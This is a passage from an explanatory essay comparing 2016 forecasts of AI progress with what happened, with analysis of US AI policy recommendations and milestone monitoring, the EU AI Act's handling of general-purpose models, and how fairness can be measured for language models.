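| StarCraft | 1 | 5 |
| LEGO | 2 | 4 |
| Bestseller | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 16 |

Altogether there are 22 concordant and 17 discordant pairs, so τ = 5/39, or about 0.13. The researchers ordered 56% of the pairs correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The four remaining milestones can't change the score much. The final τ, for all 45 pairs, will be between −0.02, if they arrive in the reverse of the expected order, and 0.24, if they arrive in the expected order.

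Leaving out the unmet milestones would make the researchers look like much better forecasters than they were. The 15 pairs of met milestones alone give a τ of 0.87, but nearly all of the researchers' errors involve tasks they expected early that haven't been achieved yet.

The doubtful verdicts also affect τ, but less. If AlphaStar counts as having met the StarCraft milestone in 2019, τ rises to 0.38. If the mathematics research milestone counts as still unmet because people chose the problems, τ is 0.26. Ignoring pairs with predicted dates less than a year apart hardly changes the result.

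The choice of milestones has a larger effect. τ is 0.41 without laundry and LEGO, and −0.33 with only laundry, LEGO, the essay, the Putnam and mathematics research. Both lists are reasonable samples of "AI tasks", but the first score suggests that the researchers had a fair idea of the order and the second that they had it backwards. The ten milestones here include all three of the survey's robot tasks, so robot tasks make up almost a third of this list, compared with less than a tenth of the original 32. Anyone who reports such a score should choose the list before looking up the outcomes, or at least publish the scores for several lists.

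### Good dates and a poor order

Levermore instead measured the accuracy of the researchers' probabilities, and the result was more favorable. In February 2023 he scored their forecasts for all 32 milestones with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by then, and ten had happened.

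He used the answers of respondents who gave years. They had given the laundry task a 50% chance of being achieved by his cut-off of 5.5 years. It hadn't been, so it added 0.25 to the total. They had given the Python task a 10% chance by 3 years and a 50% chance only by 10, so he rounded the forecast to 10%. That task had been achieved, so it added 0.81.

A forecaster can do well on this test while predicting the tasks in the wrong order, because the Brier score treats each forecast separately. Seven milestones had a 50% forecast, and three of them had happened, about as many as that forecast implies. The three were sorting long lists of numbers, grouping unfamiliar images and answering simple factual questions. The four that hadn't were laundry and three kinds of game playing. The score would be the same if the laundry robot had arrived and the question-answering system hadn't.

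About 70% of the total penalty comes from six tasks that AI had achieved even though the researchers' forecasts gave them only a 10% chance: writing Python, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of open question, explaining a game program's moves, and making a video of a scene from a new angle. All six are done on a computer. Levermore concluded that progress had been faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

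The predicted order still had some value, however. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, though he tried only one shuffle. Comparing each of the ten met milestones in his table with each of the 22 unmet ones also supports this, giving 105 concordant pairs, 57 discordant pairs and 58 ties, for a τ of about 0.30. Many of the ties arise because "10 years" was a common answer.

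His February 2023 cut-off came before the two worst misses in the table of ten. The Putnam and mathematics research milestones were both still unmet then, as the researchers had expected, so each added just 0.01 to the total. By the same rule, each would add 0.81 today. Even respondents to the 2019 repeat of the survey anticipated only part of this. They moved their date for the bestseller from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of advances in language models, but they also became more optimistic about LEGO, and their date for human-level machine intelligence barely changed, from 2058 to 2060.

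### The three signs of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council had also asked researchers how a government could recognise that general AI was approaching. Some expected narrow systems to broaden until one could handle many loosely structured tasks. The Council's example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for unification, in which one method does work that previously needed several. A third group looked for progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly.

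Transfer came first. In November 2016, a month after the Council published its report, Google researchers described a system that could translate between Japanese and Korean after training only on translations between each language and English. By 2018 researchers were regularly pre-training models on plain text and adapting them to other language tasks, and in 2019 researchers tested GPT-2 on such tasks without adapting it. Unification was more gradual. Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for translation in 2017, and by the end of 2020 researchers had used it successfully to classify images.

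The housecleaning robot has not arrived. DeGeurin mentions Neo, a home robot that attempts chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. The housecleaning sign was meant to show that machines could handle a great variety of loosely structured tasks. Language models now do this, but on a screen. An official who followed transfer between language tasks, instead of waiting for the robot, would have had several years' notice before ChatGPT.

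### Which orders flipped

For most tasks, broad, mediocre systems did arrive before expert ones. Three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore counted 22 of the 32 milestones that no system of any kind had met. But the list was written in 2016 and contains only tasks that machines could not yet do, so it leaves out narrow AI's early successes. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two months before the survey began. Protein folding is a less clear case, because AlphaFold decisively won a prediction contest in late 2020, a few months after GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT. Specialised machines still come first at some tasks, as the running robots show. The old expectation held for games with fixed rules and a clear winner, but not for most of the work people do with language.

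This claim is about breadth and doesn't mean that AGI arrived before narrow skill, because today's general models remain uneven. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from 544 questions that people find easy. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and small changes in wording. Basic visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped little there. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the test targets weak spots by design. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on seven kinds of visual perception, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that ordinary people do reliably. If AGI requires at least ordinary human ability at everything, it may still come last, as the older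 plans expected.

Language and reasoning also came before physical skill, if physical skill means using hands. The surveyed researchers expected the opposite, with laundry and LEGO coming before the school essay and decades before the Putnam. The actual order fits Knuth's remark that AI could do the "thinking" but not what people do "without thinking". Running is a partial exception, because robots outran people about two years ahead of the forecast and, by the dates used here, six months before machines did mathematics research.

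The survey can't settle whether machines could interpret ordinary requests before they could carry out long projects unsupervised, because none of its 32 milestones is a long project. The history of language models supports that order. ChatGPT handled everyday requests in 2022, but agents did not often finish a full day's software work until 2026, so in software the gap lasted about four years and has largely closed. By contrast, AlphaGo and AlphaStar pursued a goal through hundreds of moves without understanding language, much like the single-minded machines safety researchers imagined in the 2000s.

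## Testing whether a policy needed its predicted order

A plan can contain a wrong forecast and come to no harm. The US limits on commercial drone flights, for example, make equal sense whether language models arrive before household robots or after them. To find out which measures did depend on a predicted order, swap the two events, leave everything else as it was, and ask four questions about each measure:

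1. Does it still cover the thing that causes the problem?
2. Will it be ready when the problem arrives?
3. Will the people who run it have the information they need?
4. Is somebody responsible for it?

A reader can test a policy by answering the questions for the expected order and then for the reverse. The wrong forecast harms the plan only where an answer changes. If nobody is in charge of a measure in either order, the measure is bad for a reason unrelated to the forecast.

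A test that swaps the predicted order has to specify which system comes first. For the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report, the test should put a broad but mediocre general-purpose model before expert machines for most tasks, because that is what happened. Putting superintelligence first would test a different claim.

### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The National Science and Technology Council argued that superintelligence should have little weight in current policy because, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears were justified. It wrote that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

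The attraction of this argument is that nobody has to agree on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the fears are justified, and let V₁(*a*) and V₀(*a*) be the value of a policy *a* if they are and if they aren't. The expected value of the policy is

*p* V₁(*a*) + (1 − *p*) V₀(*a*).

If one policy has both the highest V₁ and the highest V₀, it has the highest expected value for every *p*, so officials who disagree completely about superintelligence can still agree on that policy.

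There was some reason to think such policies existed. Baum (2016), writing in the same month, argued that some actions could address near-term and long-term threats together. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, quotes Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics adviser at an AI company, on one example. Citizens already needed to know how software reached decisions about them, and solving that problem would also make later systems clearer. Even MIRI, which had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for years, called the Council's report "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

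The argument doesn't depend on *p*, but it still depends on when superintelligence arrives. The two best policies are nearly the same only while superintelligence is far away. If it were five years off, a government that believed the fears might want to halt certain experiments, while one that didn't would see no reason to. The Council's argument therefore works only if the "near-to-medium term" lasts a while and somebody notices when it is ending. President Obama said much the same in an interview that MIRI quotes, where he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence so that a later generation could see it coming over three decades, or five.

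Superintelligence has not arrived, so events haven't refuted the argument about it. The problem is the intermediate systems, which were neither narrow nor superintelligent.

### The recommendations in reverse order

The Council made 23 recommendations. The table applies the test to thirteen of them.

| Recommendations | Answers that change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and data for self-driving vehicles and aircraft (7–9) | None | They concern vehicles, whatever other systems exist |
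| Fairness checks when agencies use AI in decisions about individuals (16, 17) | None | The duty depends on the decision, not on the kind of system |
| Cybersecurity plans; a policy on autonomous weapons (22, 23) | None | They cover a use of AI by any system |
| Technical experts to help write rules for AI-enabled products (5) | Coverage, responsibility | One model can be part of many products, and each agency sees only its own |
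| More basic and long-term research (13); a mature field of AI safety engineering (19) | Timing | Results may come after the systems that need them |
| Monitoring of milestones at home, abroad and in industry (10–12) | Coverage, timing, information | Some milestones come too late, the first warning is due within a few years, and companies hold more of the evidence |

The other ten deal mainly with staff, teaching, public data, jobs and diplomacy, and were worth doing whether narrow or general systems came first. The Council's request for a follow-on report on automation and jobs is a borderline case. Economists can study any kind of job, but the Council expected lower-wage workers to suffer most, and a retraining programme designed around that expectation could miss many of the people affected if machines learned office work before manual work.

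On this reading, the wrong order affects six of the 23 recommendations, so the Council's "almost" was fair as a count. But the six matter more than their number suggests because they include most of what the Council proposed for general AI.

The timing problem is clearest for research. Researchers had told the Council that major advances in computer science often took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. Work begun in 2016 might therefore mature around 2031, well before the earliest date at which the White House thought general AI likely, but ChatGPT came out in 2022. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, had written to the White House that public funding could help researchers work early on machines that learn their users' values, instead of reacting to serious problems later. The Council recommended more money for basic research but left safety engineering to AI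 professionals, safety professionals and their societies.

The order of events affects monitoring in more ways. If general AI had been decades away, officials could have spent years choosing their milestones. Instead, they had two years and four months before GPT-2. The housecleaning robot, as a milestone, would have given them no warning. The Council also noted that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. It never specified what officials should do once a milestone had been reached.

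### Did anyone watch the milestones?

The Council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence was in charge. The White House had set it up in May 2016, partly for this purpose. The Council wanted it to report regularly to senior officials, keep the list of milestones up to date, and consider reporting to the public.

*National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 set of slides by Michael Garris, who co-chaired the subcommittee, gives its charter as running from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. That is less than fifteen months, though the monitoring was supposed to last decades. Garris listed milestones among the themes of the 2016 report but described no work on them. Another slide contrasts narrow with general AI and lists the inability to transfer knowledge to other domains or tasks as a feature of "Today's AI". Google's translation system had already shown such transfer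 the year before, though slides have to simplify.

The subcommittee continued past its first charter with a different job. In May 2018 the White House created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) reported that the subcommittee would become the new committee's "operations and implementation arm". The National Science and Technology Council's charter for the Select Committee lists five functions, which cover research planning, priorities, partnerships, data and computing, and coordination with other committees. None of them is to follow milestones in the field. That November, the Select Committee's members discussed how to track the government's own research plan, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update*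 (2018). The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, likewise describes what agencies had done.

The subcommittee is not known to have published a milestone report. It may have briefed officials privately, since the Council didn't require it to publish. But Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, found no sign of a working monitoring system. They wrote that technical progress had surprised governments, which didn't use metrics systematically to govern AI and relied on expert meetings that were too ad hoc and slow. They thought better monitoring was feasible. More than a year before ChatGPT, they proposed that officials count publications, follow scores on standard tests and use "scaling laws", the regular relations between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power,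 to get a rough idea of systems not yet built.

Congress requires a committee of outside experts (NAIAC) to advise the president on several subjects, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and to report at least every three years (*National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, a section of the U.S. Code that dates from January 2021). In October 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, reminded the committee of this duty (*NAIAC Public Comment*, 2023). The committee's closest work on the subject was *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which surveys broad categories of risk. NAIAC (2025), a draft report for the incoming Trump administration, has ten focus areas, from the workforce to law enforcement, but none is progress toward AGI, although the appendix reprints the duty in full. By July 2025 the committee's page at NIST, the federal standards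 institute, listed no scheduled meetings, and its summary of the committee's duties included the state of the science but not AGI.

### Failures that the order did not cause

A change of administration explains the missing milestone reports better than the wrong forecast does. The Obama administration published its recommendations three months before it left office, and its successor was more interested in American leadership in research. The Select Committee's charter omitted milestones in 2018, before GPT-2 existed and while the expected order still looked plausible. The public would have had no milestone reports even if general systems had been decades away, so the answer to the fourth question is "no" in both orders.

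The forecast probably contributed to the neglect, because people who think they have fifty years don't hurry. The neglect eased after ChatGPT, when the government founded an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models. But a forecast from 2016 can't explain the neglect that remained in January 2025, when NAIAC put the institute's budget at only about $10 million and still had no section on AGI in its own draft.

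A reader who looks only at the text of a plan can credit it with measures that nobody carried out. On paper, the 2016 policy holds up quite well even if the predicted order is wrong, because the Council told the subcommittee to revise its milestones as knowledge advanced, and honest revisions would have exposed the error. The 2021 law looks even better, since it names AGI. Running the test twice, once on the plan as written and once on what people did, avoids this mistake. The follow-on report about jobs deserves credit because the White House published it in December 2016, but the monitoring doesn't, because nobody carried it out. The Council's argument depended on the government knowing when its "near-to-medium term" was over, and without the monitoring it had no dependable way to find out.

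### Near-term and long-term camps

Researchers also argued over superintelligence. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists, who wanted attention for existing and near-term AI, and futurists, who wanted it for AI that might transform the world. He traced the presentists to the years after early predictions of human-level AI had failed, when most of the field turned to narrow systems. In effect, the presentists focused on the systems expected first and the futurists on those expected later.

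Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, observed that the standard near-term issues, such as biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, came from narrow systems, while the long-term ones mostly concerned AGI or superintelligence. They warned that choosing between two camps could lead researchers to neglect intermediate advances. Language models were one such advance. Under the reversal test, the answers on coverage and responsibility both change, because nobody specialised in models that do thousands of things badly.

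They proposed replacing the single distinction between near-term and long-term with four matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For instance, biased software already in use could affect inequality for generations, so the technology is near-term but its effects may be long-term.

Separating these questions also shows which disagreements were about timing. Conn reports that at a White House conference in 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that there was "ample time" to deal with AGI later and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. That argument fails if AGI is close. Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence didn't depend on its arriving soon, because he never claimed that it was imminent, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply to Etzioni. Prunkl and Whittlestone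 concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable the work was at the time.

Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a planet nobody had set foot on. The comparison suggests that researchers know too little to work on the problem yet, and whether that is true depends partly on which kinds of systems are built first. Once a general-purpose model exists, researchers can experiment on it, though they may still disagree about how much they can learn from it about a superintelligence.

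Kate Crawford called existential risk a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms might already be making worse. Her objection doesn't depend on whether narrow or general systems come first, because people suffer from that discrimination either way. She and the futurists disagree partly about empirical questions, such as how likely the catastrophe is and whether attention to one problem takes it away from another, and partly about values. Baum explained that many futurists count future lives equally with present ones, so even a small chance of losing them all outweighs almost any current harm. He noted the irony that the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias.

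Several authors thought the camps could cooperate anyway. Baum wanted everyone who cared about AI's effects on society to unite against building AI for its own sake. He recommended technical research that would be useful for any AI, and more AI experts in government. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argued that each side needed the other's work. Policies and collaborations formed now could shape the long term, and people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. This is the same as the Council's argument and has the same limit, since it works only as long as both sets of reasons support the same policy.

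Baum also predicted that people who cared about near-term effects would turn their attention to advanced AI as it came closer. ChatGPT's arrival partly tested this prediction, and the dispute continued. Henrik Skaug Sætra described how an open letter and a public statement about existential risk outraged some AI ethics researchers in 2023, and named Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender among the critics. Some critics doubted that language models led towards superintelligence, so ChatGPT did not make them expect it sooner. Others had objections that did not depend on when it would arrive. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) insisted that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticised longtermism, which it defined as the idea that effects on the far future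 should dominate decisions, even over something like building a hospital today.

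## Checking laws and ethics tools written for single-purpose systems

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wanted US agencies to deal with AI through the rules they already had for cars, aircraft and other products. The European Union (EU) later wrote a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, but sorted AI systems much as older laws sort products. Its central concept is the intended purpose, the use a maker declares for a product. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news site, traces this concept to EU product safety law.

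A rule of this kind works in three steps:

1. The maker declares a use. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, this includes the context and conditions of use, and regulators look for it in the instructions, the advertising and the technical documents.
2. The use sets the risk class.
3. The class sets the duties.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. The program counts as high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. The company has to manage the risks, check the quality of its data, document how the program works and make sure people can oversee it. It would have almost no duties for a program that sorts holiday photos, even if the two programs used similar methods.

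*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a medical device, or it can serve a use on the law's list. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as loans. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the requirements for high-risk systems also scale with the declared use.

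The second step fails when a model has many uses. A language model can rank job applications, suggest names for photo albums and assess borrowers, and these uses belong in different classes. If lawmakers give the model no class, its maker has no duties. If they give it the strictest class that applies to any of its possible uses, nearly every chatbot counts as high-risk. If they wait until somebody picks a use, the duties fall on a person or company that did not build the model and may know little about it. European lawmakers considered versions of all three options between 2021 and 2024.

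### How the AI Act acquired a second set of rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3 came out. A summary by the European Parliament mentions a "single future-proof definition of AI", while the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2021) objected that the definition covered only existing methods. The definition did cover language models, because they use machine learning, which was on the Commission's list of methods. The weak point turned out to be that the proposal had no suitable class for them.

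| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Council's compromise draft | No intended purpose, so no duties until somebody gives the system a regulated use |
| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Adapted high-risk duties if the system could serve high-risk uses, unless the maker excludes all of them |
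| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Duties for makers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
| August 2024 | Final law enters into force | A separate chapter for general-purpose models |

The Council of the EU (2021), where national governments negotiate, noticed the gap and added an article on general-purpose systems a year before ChatGPT's release. Its 2022 position, which would have given the makers of such systems duties, came out within a week of ChatGPT, so the governments had worked on it before the public had heard of the product. By June 2023 the difficulty was familiar. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) observed that these systems lack a particular intended purpose and can serve "an indeterminate number of objectives".

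The final law kept the old classification of AI systems by risk and added a classification of general-purpose models by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) quotes the legal definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition applies however the maker sells the model, and it doesn't require a declared use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, fall into a stricter group. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute is large enough.

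Developers of general-purpose models must also write technical documentation. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists one annex on the documentation that developers must keep and another on what they must tell companies that build the model into their own systems. The builder of a hiring tool can then declare the tool's purpose as usual, and will have some information about the model inside it.

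### Why the late addition took effect first

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the fines for breaking it. The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, have not started. Under the 2024 law, they were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

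The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are supposed to check high-risk systems, not to a failure of rules based on intended purpose or a plan to replace them. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's lag helped speed the amendment through.

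None of these causes depends on whether narrow or general systems came first. Even under the 2024 timetable, the chapter on models was due to apply a year before the duties for listed uses, and the amendment lengthened that gap to 28 months. The chapter was also easier to start because it applies to relatively few developers and one EU office supervises them. The high-risk duties cover eight areas and many kinds of product, and they need standards and authorities across 27 countries.

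The sequence still causes a problem. A developer must now give information about its model to any company that uses the model to build a credit tool, but until December 2027 that company has no high-risk duties under the Act for which to use the information. Other laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime. On the reversal test, the wrong order changed the answers on coverage and responsibility, both of which the 2024 law partly repaired, but the answer on timing is bad in either order.

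### Who declares the purpose of a chatbot?

The chapter on models did not settle when a finished chatbot, as opposed to the model inside it, is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes them. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a maker whose advertising promotes it. The Council's position of December 2022 contained a similar idea.

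A recruiter might paste 200 job applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. Under the draft, if the chatbot's maker never ruled out hiring, the chatbot was already high-risk and the maker owes the duties. If the maker clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the recruiter has changed the intended purpose and may become the provider, the law's word for the maker. She would then owe duties she could hardly fulfil, because she cannot access the training data or change the model.

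The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and so may take on the provider's duties. This differs from the Commission's guidelines when the maker has not excluded any uses. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users, had a similar problem. The Straits Times reports in *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) that ChatGPT became subject to these duties on 31 August, with four months to comply. The Commission had to fit it into an existing category and chose "search engine". Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the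 designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses.

The choice also affects supervision, because under the 2026 amendment the Commission itself supervises AI systems that qualify as very large search engines. The Commission's AI Office already had sole authority over systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The amendment extends that authority to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, with some exceptions. These changes don't define what a chatbot is for, but they make it clearer which regulator is responsible for it.

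### Fairness in a loan decision

Fairness measures depend on a fixed use even more than the law does. For example, a bank might use a program to approve or refuse loans for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 64 | 48 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 12 |
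| Approval rate | 70% | 60% |

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates. The bank fails by ten percentage points. *Equalised odds* requires the program to approve the same share of people who would repay in both groups, and the same share of people who would default. The bank passes, since it approves 80% of those who would repay (64 of 80 and 48 of 60) and 30% of those who would default (6 of 20 and 12 of 40). *Calibration*, in the simple form that compares only approvals, requires approved borrowers to be equally likely to repay in both groups. The bank fails, because 91% of approved borrowers in group A would repay and only 80% in group B.

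So the same 200 decisions are fair by one measure and unfair by the other two. This problem is old and isn't specific to language models. When the groups differ in how many people would repay, no realistic program can satisfy every measure, so somebody has to choose which to satisfy. The bank can at least calculate all three, although in practice it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

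Now suppose that people ask a general chatbot whether they should apply for a loan, and it writes them a few paragraphs of advice.

| Input to the calculation | Loan program | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse | Free text, with no fixed set of answers |
| Population | Everyone who applied to the bank | Whoever happens to ask |
| Group | On record, or possible to estimate | Rarely stated, though the wording may give clues |
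| Outcome | Repaid or defaulted | Usually unknown |

An approval rate can't be calculated because there are no decisions to count and no list of applicants to divide by. An evaluator could instead measure the share of answers that encourage the person to apply, but another could just as reasonably measure length, tone or accuracy.

### Are fair language models impossible?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and argued that none carries over to a general-purpose large language model (LLM). This goes further than the familiar claim that fairness measures conflict with each other, because they think a model can't satisfy even one serious measure across all its uses.

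One definition of fairness, fairness through unawareness, requires removing sensitive information. A bank can delete the gender column from its data, but nobody can remove gender from a huge body of text, where it affects pronouns, names and stories. Language models can also guess personal details from what people write. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, whose trip to South America was easy because she had grown up in Portugal. If an editor removes the country to hide her national origin, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy, presumably because she could speak Portuguese in Brazil.

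Different uses also need different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. If developers removed every attribute that is sensitive in any use, the model would have too little information to be useful. Group fairness measures also apply only to a particular population, and developers can't confine a general model to one town's loan applicants. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a nontrivial model cannot be fair across every population on which people might use it.

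Two components that are each fair can make an unfair system when a developer combines them. Some fairness measures cannot be applied because what they measure is absent. A search engine can give a city's coffee shops equal exposure, but if a chatbot answers a question about roasting coffee without sending anyone to a website, the sites it learned from get no exposure to divide.

The paper's title overstates its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they haven't measured how far a model could satisfy the old ones. Several of the obstacles they describe concern the amount of work required, such as covering the many combinations of populations, uses and attributes. They do show that a developer can't certify a general model as fair once and expect that to hold in every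 context. They recommend tests for particular contexts instead, and much of the later work has taken this approach.

### Testing a general model in one use

The most direct approach is to test a general model in one fixed use. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small language models act as mortgage underwriters. They took 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused in 2023 and showed each one to the models twice, with the applicant's finances unchanged. One version placed the home in its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other placed it in a mostly white neighbourhood of the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The models had to answer "approve" or "deny" and pick reasons from a standard list of nine.

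Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so it would pass a check of approval rates. But when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the white one. It also cited "Other", which an applicant can't do much about, in 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the white ones.

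Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. These figures may not apply to real lenders, because the models were small, they saw no credit scores, no person reviewed their answers, and the prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little financial information.

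Other researchers have tried to measure fairness in the text itself. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested career advice from GPT-4 and LLaMA. Both models helped people of every identity tested, but the quality of the answers differed systematically. One person might read "You should take the lead on visible projects", while another might get a hedged suggestion to consider extra duties "if appropriate". *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) replaced test questions with conversations among several models and varied the speakers' identities.

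Most of these methods change one detail about a person and compare the answers, so they don't need a list of applicants or a later outcome. For the same reason, they can show that two people got different answers, but not which answer was right.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four groups defined by gender and religion. When the model continued a story, its use of stereotyped words exceeded a 5% limit for all four groups. When it wrote a personnel memo, it stayed within the limit for all four. An auditor who tested only memos would therefore have missed the stereotyping in stories.

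The older methods still work where the use, the inputs and the outcomes are all known. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compared the profit on a large American online lender's loans to different groups, with access to everything the lender's pricing model took into account. If a lender overcharges a group relative to its risk, loans to that group should earn more. Loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women, which suggests that both groups had relatively favourable terms. Nobody could run this test on a chatbot's advice, because the uses, inputs and outcomes are not all known.

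To check for bias, developers often need sensitive data such as ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The European Union's 2024 AI Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. A 2026 amendment extends the permission, with the same safeguards, to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that make or use other AI systems and models.

### Model cards

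A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model for the people who may use it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format so that buyers could compare models on fairness and ethics as well as ordinary performance. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the card's nine sections, including intended use, metrics and ethical considerations. The section on intended use also names out-of-scope uses. The 2019 paper gave two examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. For a smile detector, a developer can list the intended uses on half a page and test most of them.

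Developers kept the format when they moved to general-purpose models, and the AI Act now requires much of this kind of documentation in the EU. The contents have become harder to compare. Vladimirova and colleagues found that the reports for Mixtral and GPT-5 mention standard bias tests, the card for Gemini 3 Pro focuses on safety and review processes, and the DeepSeek 3 report contains little or no explicit discussion of bias. They propose an additional "Fairness Card", in which developers would state which prompts they used, which groups they compared, who or what scored the answers, and how they counted refusals. Readers could then see why two audits of the same model disagree. A hospital or bank would still have to test the model in its own work to learn whether it is fair there.

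### Medical devices

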